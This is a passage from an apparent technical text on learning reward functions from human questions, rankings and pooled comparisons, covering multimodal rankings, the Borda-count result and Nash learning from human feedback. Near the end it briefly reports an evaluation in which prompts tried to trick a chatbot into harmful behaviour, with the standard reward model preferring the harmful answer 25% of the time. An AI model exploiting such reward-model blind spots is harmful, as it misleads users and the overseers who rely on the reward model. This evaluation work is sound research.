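Answering questions was much less physically demanding than giving further demonstrations (3.8 versus 31.7 on a standard workload scale). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 versus 24.2), but that difference was not statistically significant.

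A question can provide information without being useful to ask. If the machine's belief in one preference is 0.6, an answer that is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03 bits of information but can't improve the machine's choice of route. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) raises a different objection to asking the most informative questions. These questions tend to offer paths that tie under the robot's current estimate, and such paths often score poorly, so the user keeps seeing unimpressive paths and may think the robot isn't learning.

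### Learning several rewards from rankings

A machine can also learn the behaviour types from comparisons instead of demonstrations, but single comparisons from unidentified people may not be enough. In the group where half want to pass as close to the glass as possible and half as far away as possible, people would split evenly between any two of the paths at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres. A group of people who don't care about distance would also split evenly, so their answers wouldn't distinguish the two groups.

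Rankings distinguish people with opposing preferences from indifferent people. Those with opposing preferences rank the paths near–middle–far or far–middle–near, so none of them put the middle first. Indifferent people produce all six orders equally often, so they put the middle first a third of the time. A ranking contains this extra information because all the choices in it come from one person.

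Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use this to learn one reward function per type from unlabelled rankings. They assume that a person picks a favourite by the Boltzmann model, then picks a favourite from the remaining paths, and so on. If type *m* supplies a share *αₘ* of the rankings, the probability of ranking *K* paths in the order *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x_K* is

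Σₘ *αₘ* Πᵢ [exp(*Rₘ*(*xᵢ*)) / Σⱼ exp(*Rₘ*(*xⱼ*))], where *j* runs from *i* to *K*

The program infers the shares and the rewards together, and chooses each set of paths by information gain. Unlimited rankings of *K* paths are guaranteed to be able to distinguish *M* types if *M* is at most ⌊(*K* − 2)/2⌋!, where ! means factorial. So six paths are enough to distinguish two types, and eight paths are enough for six types.

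In one study, pairs of participants ranked videos of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The usual fruit shelf was full, another was for cooked meals, and the third had plenty of room but was for toys. The program didn't know which of the two people had given each ranking. Choosing questions by information gain instead of at random reduced the data needed by about 10%. The reduction was about 35% in a spacecraft-landing game, where the 24 participants followed one of two assigned goals instead of their own preferences.

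The engineer must tell the program how many types there are, and each learned reward still has the ambiguities of any reward inferred from behaviour. Ranking six videos also takes more effort than choosing between two. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes mild conditions under which only two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types, provided the data link both comparisons to the same person.

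### Comparisons pooled from many people

Developers of language models often pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such a model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. The rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If 60% of users are type A and type B really cares ten times as much, the comparisons favour left even though right has the higher average reward. In the paper's example, a chatbot for college applicants learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students because most of its users are well off and prefer other content. People may also gain from misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure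 of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, such as following the wishes of one person chosen at random.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer and favour answers whose low-end score is still good. They tested it on comparisons that mixed two goals, being helpful and avoiding harm. When prompts tried to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, the standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The cautious version did so 13% of the time and was almost as accurate at judging helpfulness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that the Borda result changes if developers first reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice, because the reward model instead ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. But majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score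 can represent, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of people grows. Nash learning from human feedback avoids the single score by looking for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When each person contributes one comparison, no other method has a substantially better worst-case guarantee than Nash learning for people's average reward, provided everyone's rewards lie on the same scale from 0 to 1.
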